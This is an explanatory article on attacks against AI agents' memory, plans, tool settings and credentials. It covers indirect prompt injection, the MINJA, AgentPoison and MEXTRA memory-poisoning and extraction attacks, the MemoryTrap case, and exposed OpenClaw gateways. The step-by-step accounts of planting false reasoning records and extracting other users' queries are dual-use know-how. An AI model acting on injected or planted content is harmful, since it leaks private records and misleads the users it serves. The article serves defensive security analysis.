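# Attacks on an AI agent's internal state: memory, plans, tool settings and model weights

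## What an agent's internal state is and how attackers reach it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and work through a task in several steps. On each call, the model takes in text and predicts the text that should follow, and it keeps nothing between calls. Files or databases outside the model hold what the agent seems to remember, the rules it works under and the steps it still has to take, and the software copies this material into the model's input when needed. The stored material and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs) make up the agent's internal state. Attackers who read this state may obtain private records or passwords, and those who alter it change what the agent does next, often with nothing on the screen to alert the user.

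Agents store their internal state under many different filenames, so defining it by function works better than listing files. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) count a stored resource as part of the state if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or the knowledge it retains. Their study excludes attacks on model weights, but the weights plainly fit this definition.

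### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent on her laptop to pay the week's invoices. Before the model runs, the software assembles its input. The input starts with an instruction file, which identifies the firm the agent works for and requires it to ask before paying more than €500. Saved memories come next, such as a note from March that the rent goes out on the first of the month. Tool descriptions follow, one for searching the mailbox and one for making bank transfers, each with a sentence or two on when to use the tool. If the agent already has a plan (find the invoices, match them to orders, pay), the software adds it, and the owner's request comes last.

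The model replies with more text, part of which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software extracts this part and runs the search, which returns eleven emails. The software adds the emails to the input and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the plan is finished. It then saves whatever the agent has marked as worth keeping, such as a note that one supplier now bills in two parts.

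Agents differ in how they load such notes back into the model's input, and the difference matters a good deal to an attacker. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

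### One stream of text

By the second call, the owner's rules and the emails of eleven outsiders form a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software tags each part of the sequence by its source, such as the user or a tool. Developers train models to rank the sources by these tags and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions, but models do not do this reliably.

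*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models assign roles to text using "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role it has assigned to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text still influenced the assigned role more than the tags did. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's.

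A probe reading is only indirect evidence about behaviour. But across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. In a more direct test, the researchers rephrased injected text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

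Crude attacks often fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, it worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where it worked in 26%. They attribute this resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks. If so, the low success rates are weak evidence that models would resist an attack with unfamiliar wording.

The general name for attacks of this kind is indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model then follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who, without any access to the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it.

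The post contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C concludes that the risk may never go away entirely, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do.

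### The parts of the state

The table sets out the usual arrangement. Products vary, and a single file can hold more than one part.

| Part | What it holds | Where it usually sits | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts about the user, records of past tasks, saved procedures | Text files or a database, on the user's machine or the provider's servers | The agent, in the course of its work; the user |
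| Instructions | Identity, rules, guidance on using tools | Instruction files and the system prompt | The developer or the user; in some set-ups the agent, with approval |
| Plan | Steps done and steps to come | The session's history or a task file | The agent, at almost every step |
| Tool configuration | Which tools exist, what they do, which actions need approval | Settings files; descriptions may come from the tool's supplier | The user or an administrator; the supplier |
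| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The provider's servers, or the user's device | The developer, by further training or a new release |

The last column shows the security problem. An administrator can lock an instruction file that nobody edits for months, but an agent needs to write to its memory for that memory to be useful. Chen and colleagues use the term "self-state attacks" for hostile changes that a compromised agent makes to its own files with permissions it legitimately holds.

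Memory also has more entrances than the word "save" suggests. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to write something down:

- Text in the input tells it to remember something.
- A standing policy in the system prompt tells it to keep anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- The session ends or the input grows too long, and the model condenses the history into a summary that the software keeps.
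- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

Only the first requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to save, so a false statement can enter memory just by sounding useful. A saved procedure is the most valuable target because the agent will later carry out its steps, whereas a saved fact only informs its reasoning.

### Reading, altering and the ways in

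Reading an agent's internal state is a different attack from altering it, though reading often prepares the way for altering. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and several of its entries cover only reading. An attacker may open an agent's dashboard or settings files, or simply ask the agent which tools it has, according to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. Developers often leave keys and access tokens in the settings files for convenience, according to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*. Those keys open databases and cloud accounts directly, so the harm can spread well past the agent.

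Attackers reach the state by four routes: an exposed service, planted content, a compromised supplier and access to the device.

**An exposed service** is the simplest route. If the owner leaves an agent's control panel open to the internet without a password, a stranger can use it to see and change anything a user could, without having to mislead the model.

**Planted content** relies on indirect prompt injection or simply on false information. The attacker leaves a document, web page or email where one of the agent's tools will retrieve it, and can word it to match common queries, as MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes. This route requires the least access and knowledge. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, the attacker could not see the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and did not know which model the agent ran on.

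**A compromised supplier** puts hostile material inside something the user chose to install. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tools whose descriptions, parameters or hidden logic an attacker has changed, including tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services. A compromised supplier of training data can also alter the model's weights before the agent runs, through data poisoning.

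Cisco's researchers found a case of the supplier route in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. One of them described it in May 2026 in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, an open community that produces security guidance. A developer copied a code repository and let Claude Code help with it. Claude Code suggested installing missing packages, and the developer agreed. The hostile payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments. It also influenced highly trusted instructions through the system prompt. Its effects carried over to other projects and survived a reboot. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, which closed the path Cisco had found.

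**Access to the device** means that the attacker has a login, malware on the machine or the machine itself. The attacker can then edit the agent's memory and settings as ordinary files. If the agent runs on an embedded model (one whose weights are stored on the user's device), the attacker can also try to copy or replace the weights. Conversely, MITRE's *Local AI Agent* warns that someone who takes over a local agent by any other route gains the agent's level of access to the computer.

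### Why a saved change outlasts the session

An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's input, so it ends with the session unless the agent reads the same page again. An injection saved to memory can last longer. Suppose one of the eleven emails falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves this as a fact. Even if the owner deletes the email, the software will still put the note into the model's input next month, where it will look like something the agent already knew. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from, so neither the model nor the owner has much information for judging whether the note is reliable.

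A write alone achieves nothing, however. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, divide memory poisoning into three stages: the agent must write the false content, later retrieve it, and then act on it. As a formula:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

In an invented example, the agent saves the false account number with probability 0.9, retrieves it for a given later request with probability 0.5 and relies on it with probability 0.8. The attack then succeeds on that request with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A defence that lowers any one of these probabilities lowers the attack's chance of success by the same proportion, so halving the chance of retrieval lowers it from 0.36 to 0.18.

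Persistence gives the attacker several chances to cause harm with one email. With the same invented numbers, each relevant request carries a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of harm once the note is in memory. If five such requests are independent, the chance of at least one success is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 0.83.

The "if" in each term matters because the stages interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues tested four attacks on four memory systems and found that tuning hostile text to appear in later searches reduced the rate at which it was successfully written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Retrieval then fell from 93.1% to 77.9% because the agent summarised and reworded what it saved.

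Published rates therefore need care when multiplied. Zang and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, MINJA, for comparison. They report that the agent retrieved MINJA's memories 87.6% of the time and that the attack steered the agent 48.2% of the time. The retrieval figure counts any memory derived from the hostile text, even one that has lost the harmful part. The 48.2% already covers the whole chain, so multiplying it by the retrieval rate would understate the attack's success.

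The figures from Dash and colleagues fit the formula better, with the last two stages merged. On average, hostile content entered OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of attempts and Hermes's in 66.67%. When it did, it influenced a later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

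Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's freer saving policy and its automatic loading of memory, which also make it convenient. The exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between the agents, because both agents were tested on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the follow-up request was always related to the planted entry, which a real user's next request may not be.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks

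Security teams mostly refer to these attacks by their codes in two lists. In MITRE's ATLAS, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers manipulation of the context a model works from, with one variant for saved memory and another for a conversation thread. According to MITRE's *Thread*, hostile text in a thread lasts as long as the thread does, which can be several sessions, and it can reach several people if they share the thread. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081) covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, connected tools and the controls that require a human's approval. According to that entry, such a change affects every agent sharing the configuration.

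The other list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is memory and context poisoning. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that poisoned memory, retrieved documents or embeddings (numerical representations of text that search systems use) influence what an agent does later.

ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does and OWASP by the kind of risk the organisation faces, so their categories do not match exactly. MemoryTrap affected both memory and configuration, so it falls under AML.T0080 and AML.T0081, but its discoverer classifies it only under ASI06. An altered plan fits OWASP's first entry, agent goal hijack, at least as well as the sixth, because the first covers malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decision path.

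## Exposed OpenClaw agents: reading the state through misconfiguration

In January 2026, researchers read the internal state of strangers' OpenClaw agents through control panels left open to the internet. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server. They give it tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can read files, run commands and use any account they connect.

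Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later, so reports from those weeks use three names for the same software. Censys, a company that scans the public internet, saw installations grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week (*OpenClaw in the Wild*).

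### What OpenClaw keeps on disk

Much of an OpenClaw agent's internal state sits in ordinary text files in one folder of the user's home directory. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as of March 2026. SOUL.md sets the agent's personality and guidelines, and MEMORY.md holds the knowledge it has accumulated. A settings file and some environment files hold the keys and tokens the agent uses to log in to other services. OpenClaw stores these credentials in plain text rather than in the operating system's password store. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software also saves its conversations, session state and logs locally.

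A long-running program called the gateway connects all this to the outside. It receives messages from the chat apps, passes each one to the right session and returns the agent's reply. It also serves the Control UI, a browser dashboard where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. Anyone who gets into the gateway can therefore see roughly what the owner sees.

### How strangers got in

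OpenClaw's current documentation page *Network exposure* gives two defaults for the gateway. On an ordinary computer, the gateway listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to talk to itself and which other machines cannot reach. In a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network, it listens on all network interfaces unless the owner has chosen otherwise. Accounts of the exposure disagree about the default, partly because they do not separate these two cases. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* attributes leaks to the default settings, while Censys described the software in January as listening locally, which matches the documentation for ordinary computers.

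Kaspersky's complaint does hold for authentication. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that until late January 2026 the gateway did not require a password or token by default. This did little harm while only the owner's machine could connect, but many owners wanted to reach the agent from elsewhere.

Some owners opened the gateway directly. People who run OpenClaw in Docker, a common container system, have a reason to do this. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, a gateway on the container's own loopback address is unreachable even from the host machine, and one suggested remedy is to listen on all interfaces. Docker also sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules, so an owner can close the port in the host's usual firewall and still leave it open to the internet.

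Others kept the gateway on loopback and put a reverse proxy in front of it. A reverse proxy is a server that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to a program behind it. Breached.Company sets out how this failed:

1. The owner installs the proxy on the same machine as the gateway.
2. A stranger opens the proxy's public address.
3. The proxy makes its own connection to the gateway. Because both run on one machine, this connection comes from 127.0.0.1.
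4. The gateway approves local connections automatically, so it lets the stranger in without asking for credentials.

OpenClaw had a sound cryptographic method for recognising devices, but skipped it when automatically approving local connections. An owner who checked the listening address would have seen the safe setting. Technically skilled owners could make the mistake too. Breached.Company reports that one exposed installation belonged to an "AI Systems engineer".

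### What researchers reached

Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm DVULN, found that an open control panel exposed the agent's complete configuration file with every credential in it, including API keys, bot tokens and signing keys, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The panel also gave access to months of private messages and attachments from every connected platform. Kaspersky reports that O'Reilly obtained keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens and Slack accounts, among other things.

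Access to the panel led to control of the agent. MITRE's (2026) review of OpenClaw incidents describes how a researcher typed requests into the panel's chat box, had the agent run its skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), and gained root access, which carries unlimited rights, inside the container. Kaspersky describes the same work as command execution with full administrator privileges but does not mention the container. Root access inside the container gives an intruder the agent and everything stored with it, but the container still separates the intruder from the rest of the machine. Many home installations have no container, so the agent's commands run with all the rights of the owner's account.

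An intruder at the chat box still depends on the model to carry out requests, and models differ in what they refuse. Wang and colleagues ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five related products. With GPT-5.4-Mini as its model, OpenClaw carried out 71.4% of the reconnaissance requests but none of the requests to send data out. With Kimi-K2.5, attacks obtained credentials in 28.57% of cases and sent data out in 20%, and requests succeeded most often when they looked like debugging or a check of permissions. An intruder at an open panel, however, can read the credentials without going through the model, because the panel shows the configuration file.

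O'Reilly also warned, in a post on X that Krebs on Security quotes, that whoever controls the gateway can remove or rewrite the agent's messages before the owner sees them. Because the owner sees the messages only through the gateway, an intruder could hide signs of the break-in from the one person likely to notice.

### Attacks that need no open port

A flaw in the Control UI, CVE-2026-25253, put owners at risk even if they kept the gateway on loopback. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the dashboard took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, without checking it. The dashboard then immediately connected to that address and sent the owner's saved token, which grants control of the agent. An attacker could steal the token by getting the owner to click a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway.

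With the token, the attacker could connect to the owner's real gateway, loosen its restrictions on tools and run commands. Restricting the gateway to loopback did not prevent this, because the attack began with an outgoing connection from the owner's browser. MITRE adds that researchers reached the local gateway by cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another service. They then turned off the agent's requests for confirmation and ran commands on the host machine, outside the container. Stealing the token, which is part of the agent's state, let them change another part, its tool configuration.

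The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Steinberger's project fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January according to The Hacker News (2026) and on 29 January according to Techzine. The public record of the flaw followed on 1 February. According to GCVE (2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw two days later. It rated the technical impact as total, but listed only a proof of concept and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. Li and colleagues describe a different mechanism under the same vulnerability number, in which a hostile page gets into the gateway by guessing, but the advisory does not mention guessing.

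OpenClaw relies on ordinary file permissions to protect the agent's files, so any program running under the owner's account, including malware, can normally read them without a link or a gateway. Li and colleagues mention a weather skill that looked harmless but stole API keys from the agent's environment file. Kaspersky describes other malicious skills that installed a general-purpose stealer, which took files, browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and cloud credentials. Such a stealer can collect an agent's secrets even if it wasn't designed to target agents, as long as those secrets are in the files it takes.

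A stolen gateway token is useful only to someone who can reach that gateway, so binding the gateway to loopback still limits the damage. A stolen API key for a model or cloud service generally works from anywhere until the owner revokes it. Updating OpenClaw after a theft does not revoke the copied keys, so the owner has to replace each one.

### How many agents were exposed

Published counts of "exposed" OpenClaw agents range from under a thousand to half a million. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* attributes part of the confusion to the word "exposed". A scanner may find that an agent is reachable from the internet and recognise it as OpenClaw from its web page, even though the agent requires a password from every visitor. The dangerous case is a reachable agent that lets visitors in without valid credentials.

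Early reports differed on how many exposed gateways lacked authentication. An X user called fmdz scanned for open gateways and found 954. Kaspersky states that all of them ran without authentication, but The Decoder says "many" did, which fits the other evidence better. O'Reilly's own search on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, returned more than 1,800 control panels. According to HackingPassion, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication and the rest were somewhere in between. Censys likewise found that most of the 21,639 installations it found required a token.

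Exposure is separate from vulnerability, which depends on the version of the software an agent runs. BeyondMachines reports more than 40,000 reachable installations, of which about 15,200 had flaws that allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on the machine from a distance. A fully updated agent can still have an open panel, and an outdated agent that no scanner can see is still vulnerable to the one-click attack, CVE-2026-25253. Even then, an attacker cannot break in at will, because the owner has to follow the link first.

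The number of agents that attackers entered is the least certain of these figures. Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours some visitors were sending attacks written for the gateway's protocol. This is good evidence that people were hunting for such agents, but we can't infer from a decoy how many real ones they got into. Marr, in *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, reports compromised installations at several cloud providers, so attackers did enter at least some real agents.

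Most of the larger figures show only how many installations were reachable, and each was obtained by a different method. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, gives the number of installations that the security-rating firm Bitsight observed over 13 days, which may include some that were no longer reachable by the end. Etay Maor of Cato Networks found the highest figure in a live search of Censys data during an interview with VentureBeat, according to Claw Times. The lower figure for the same month, published on longform.social, also comes from Censys data.

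| Date in 2026 | Count | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 954 | Open gateway ports in a simple scan | The Decoder |
| Late January | Over 1,800 | Control panels listed on Shodan | HackingPassion |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages titled with either of the agent's two earlier names | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Installations seen at any point in the period | Cruz |
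| Early 2026 | Over 40,000 | Reachable installations, about 15,200 of them vulnerable | BeyondMachines |
| February | 135,000 | Exposed installations, by SecurityScorecard's count | longform.social |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Internet-facing installations in a live Censys search | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Live installations that Censys data identified by how the application responds | longform.social |

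The two figures for late March differ by a factor of about eight, although both use data from the same company and are only days apart. The searches probably matched different things, since seven out of every eight agents are unlikely to have vanished in that time. The method behind the figure of 63,070 is better described, and it involved recognising the application and checking that it was live.

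Longform.social compares the 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and reports a fall of roughly 53% in six weeks. Exposure may well have fallen, but the two firms used different methods, so that could explain part of the drop. Even the smaller number is about three times what Censys counted at the end of January. It also doesn't show how many of those agents a stranger could have accessed, which matters more to their owners than the total.

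Mixing the counts can overstate or understate the risk. Li and colleagues report more than 15,000 exploitable agents alongside 500,000 internet-facing ones, which suggests that about 3% were exploitable. BeyondMachines reports 15,200 alongside 40,000, which gives 38%. The 38% figure is safer to use because BeyondMachines presents the 15,200 as a subset of the 40,000. Neither percentage measures how many agents had missing passwords.

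### Ordinary fixes and new defaults

O'Reilly told 404 Media (*Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*) that every weakness he found had been a problem in ordinary software for decades. He recommends equally familiar remedies: requiring authentication, keeping the control panel off the public internet, giving the agent only the access its work needs, and running it in an isolated environment. When Censys made its January count, OpenClaw's documentation already recommended an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login, for remote use. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, also recommends logging the agent's actions and having a rehearsed plan for replacing its credentials after a break-in.

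Owners need several of these measures at once. Microsoft's guidance of 19 February, which OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained* summarises, recommends both loopback and authentication because neither is enough alone. The reverse-proxy failures show why, since strangers could still reach those gateways even though they were on loopback. Attackers could exploit the one-click flaw despite both measures, and only the update fixed it.

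The project has also changed what happens when an owner does nothing. OpenClaw Hub dates the compulsory token to version 2026.1.29, the same release that fixed the one-click flaw, and this agrees with Fogel and Cohen's account of the earlier default. According to the current documentation:

- The set-up process creates a token even for a gateway on loopback.
- A gateway set to listen on any other address refuses to start without authentication.
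- If a connection carries the headers that a proxy adds, and the owner has not listed that proxy as trusted, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local. With authentication switched off, it rejects the connection outright.
- The gateway refuses blank tokens and the placeholder tokens printed in its own documentation.

The third change fixes the specific mistake behind the reverse-proxy failures. An owner can still turn off authentication for a gateway on loopback, although the set-up process no longer offers this. The gateway also still automatically approves most new devices that connect directly from the same machine. According to OpenClaw, anyone who holds the shared token has the owner's full rights over the gateway's web interfaces, even if they request narrower permissions. This would include a thief who copies the token from a settings file.

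Better defaults also help only the owners who install them. OpenClaw cannot update every installation centrally, as Claw Times notes, so each owner has to update their own. When Techzine reported on the February scans, most of the agents the scans had found were still running versions older than the patch.

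## Reading and writing memory through ordinary queries: MEXTRA and MINJA

Some agents use a single memory for many users, and any of those users can attack it without an open port or a stolen token. For example, a hospital might give its doctors and nurses one agent for searching patient records. Each time the agent answers a question, it saves the question and the method it used. When it gets a new question, it adds the most similar saved examples to the model's input. A nurse's question can therefore help the agent answer a doctor's, but this also puts the nurse's text in the model's input while the agent is working for the doctor.

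Researchers have shown that attackers can both read and write an agent's memory. The MEXTRA attack gets the agent to reveal what other people asked, and MINJA plants records that change the answers other people get. Both require only an ordinary user's ability to send queries and see the results.

### Getting the agent to return other people's requests

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA and tested it on two agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing and running code. RAP shops on Webshop, a simulated online store, by typing searches and clicking buttons. Each agent's memory held 200 records. For every query, EHRAgent retrieved the four most similar records and RAP retrieved three.

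Asking an agent to repeat its whole input works badly because the input also contains long descriptions of tools and databases. EHRAgent responded to such a request with a summary of those descriptions. RAP is harder still because it only takes actions on a web page and never writes a reply. A MEXTRA query therefore has two parts. The first asks specifically for the retrieved examples, before any other task. The second names a place where the agent can output them, which for RAP is the shop's search box.

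A single query can reveal only the three or four records retrieved for it, so the attacker needs queries that retrieve different records. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 variations, which recovered 50 of EHRAgent's 200 stored requests and 26 of RAP's. The queries had retrieved 55 and 27 different records in all, so the agents revealed nearly every record that reached the model's input. The totals were low mainly because the queries kept retrieving the same records. The researchers allowed up to three tries per query, so a real attacker might need more than 30 attempts.

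The number of leaked requests depended heavily on how the agent searched its memory. EHRAgent ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to comparing embeddings, which capture meaning, the number of leaked requests fell from 50 to 20. This is probably because 30 ways of asking for old records all mean much the same thing, so a search by meaning keeps finding the same records. An attacker who knows this can add words from unrelated topics to the queries. With 50 queries, this raised the number of different records RAP retrieved from 35 to 84, although RAP did not reveal all of them.

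Leakage also increased when the agent retrieved more records per query and when the attacker sent more queries, with no clear slowdown by the fiftieth query. As EHRAgent's memory grew from 50 records to 500, the number of requests the same attack recovered rose from 31 to 59, but the share of stored requests recovered fell from 62% to 12%, so any one request was less likely to leak.

### AgentPoison and write access to the store

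To alter a shared memory, an attacker first has to get a hostile record into it. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker already had partial write access to the memory, and studied what the attacker could achieve with a few planted records.

AgentPoison creates a backdoor that causes harm only when the user's query contains a particular trigger phrase. An optimisation program chooses the phrase to bring the embeddings of queries containing it close together and far from those of ordinary queries. The planted records also contain the phrase, so a query with the trigger retrieves them and little else. Ordinary queries rarely retrieve them, and the agents' accuracy on those queries fell by only 0.74% on average.

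Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests, and the attacker's intended final outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6%. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 for the driving agent and two among about 700 for EHRAgent. They report that less than 0.1% of records were poisoned, which is correct for the driving agent, but the share for EHRAgent was nearly 0.3%.

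Write access is plausible where an outside company hosts the store, or where the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. It is much less plausible for a colleague with an ordinary account. The trigger is a second obstacle, because it has to appear in the victim's query, which the attacker does not write.

### How MINJA gets the agent to write the record

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both assumptions. Their attacker can neither edit the memory nor touch anyone else's queries. The aim is to make the agent treat one thing as another, for instance by answering questions about patient A from patient B's data. The attack runs as follows:

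1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B's number.
2. The agent believes the note, repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B. It saves the question and the reasoning as one record.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the note removed. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and makes the same substitution. The attacker continues until nothing of the note remains.
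4. The memory now contains an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that answers it from B's data.
5. A doctor later asks about A. The agent retrieves the planted records because they resemble the doctor's question, and the model follows their reasoning.

The last step works because language models readily imitate examples in their input, which is why agents store worked examples. The planted record looks like an ordinary solved case, with reasoning the agent wrote itself, and contains no command for a filter to detect. Some agents save a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but here the attacker is the user and can approve it.

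Shortening the note gradually makes the attack only slightly more successful. In a test on three pairs of drugs, the success rate was 87.8% with this step and 82.2% without it.

Dong and colleagues ran MINJA against EHRAgent, RAP and a question-answering agent they built. EHRAgent used MIMIC-III and eICU, two large collections of real hospital data. The question-answering agent used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each row of the table, the researchers tried nine pairs of a victim term and a substitute.

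| Agent and model | Data | What the attacker changes | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | The drug | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | The answer chosen | 100% | 68.9% |
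| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | The answer chosen | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success was above 95% in every row, but attack success was above 70% in only three of the six. The rates differ because they measure different tasks. Injection success is the share of the attacker's own queries for which the agent produced the altered reasoning. This is easy for the agent because it has just saved an almost identical question from the previous round.

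Attack success is the share of new questions about the victim that the agent answers with the altered reasoning. These questions resemble the planted records less closely, so the agent is less likely to retrieve the records, and they fit less well as examples. Attack success therefore covers writing, retrieving and using a record, while injection success covers only the writing. Attack success also varied with the pair chosen, from 43.3% to 76.7% among the MIMIC-III patients.

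Using a more capable model did not protect the agent. RAP was more vulnerable with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, and attacks on the question-answering agent succeeded more than 90% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Models that learn better from examples may also be more easily misled by bad ones. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

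### What happens when the memory holds real records

In MINJA's tests, EHRAgent started with only four records in memory and the other two agents with none. The researchers mixed the attack with 50 harmless queries from other users, or 30 for MMLU, but none of these mentioned the victim. When they increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but barely changed on Webshop. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so the agent is more likely to retrieve harmless records instead of the planted ones.

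Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these conditions were idealised and tested the attack on a memory that already held correct records about the victim. They attacked a health-record agent with 50 versions of the false note, using one victim, one substitute patient and one final question. The fuller memory held six legitimate records, of which four were general health queries and two were about the victim.

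| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per query | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

With an empty memory, the results were close to MINJA's 57% for swapped patients. Six legitimate records in memory nearly eliminated the attack, because the agent ranked records by edit distance and a genuine question about the victim is closer to the doctor's question than a planted one that also names a second patient. Retrieving more records brought the planted ones back into the model's input and raised attack success again, just as it increased MEXTRA's leakage. Edit distance helped the defender here, although it helped the attacker in MEXTRA.

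Sunil and colleagues infer that attacks on real hospital systems, with perhaps millions of records, would be much harder. Their result supports this for patients whom staff have asked about before. But a newly admitted patient may have no records in the agent's memory, however large it is, and the attack would then compete only with questions about other patients. In MINJA's own test with 100 such queries, the attack still succeeded 31.1% of the time.

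The attack in this study was also weaker than the original. It used two queries, or four in the runs with deeper retrieval, whereas MINJA used 15 different questions per victim and shortened the note attached to each one several times. Doubling the queries from two to four had no significant effect when the agent retrieved three records, but planting dozens of records might. The study gives good reason to doubt that MINJA's reported rates would hold for a memory in regular use, but it tested only one pair of patients, which is too few to estimate what the rates would be.

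Another objection, from Wang, Yang and colleagues' *MemPoison* (2026), is that AgentPoison and MINJA treat the stored record as an exact copy of the exchange. Many newer memory systems extract a few facts and reword them, which can separate a planted claim from the words that would later retrieve it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks fail against such systems. This conclusion is too strong, since the version of MINJA that Zang and colleagues adapted still worked nearly half the time. Wang and colleagues also got around the rewording by making the trigger look like a name, which models tend to leave unchanged. Their attack succeeded in up to 95% of attempts.

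### Filters and trust scores

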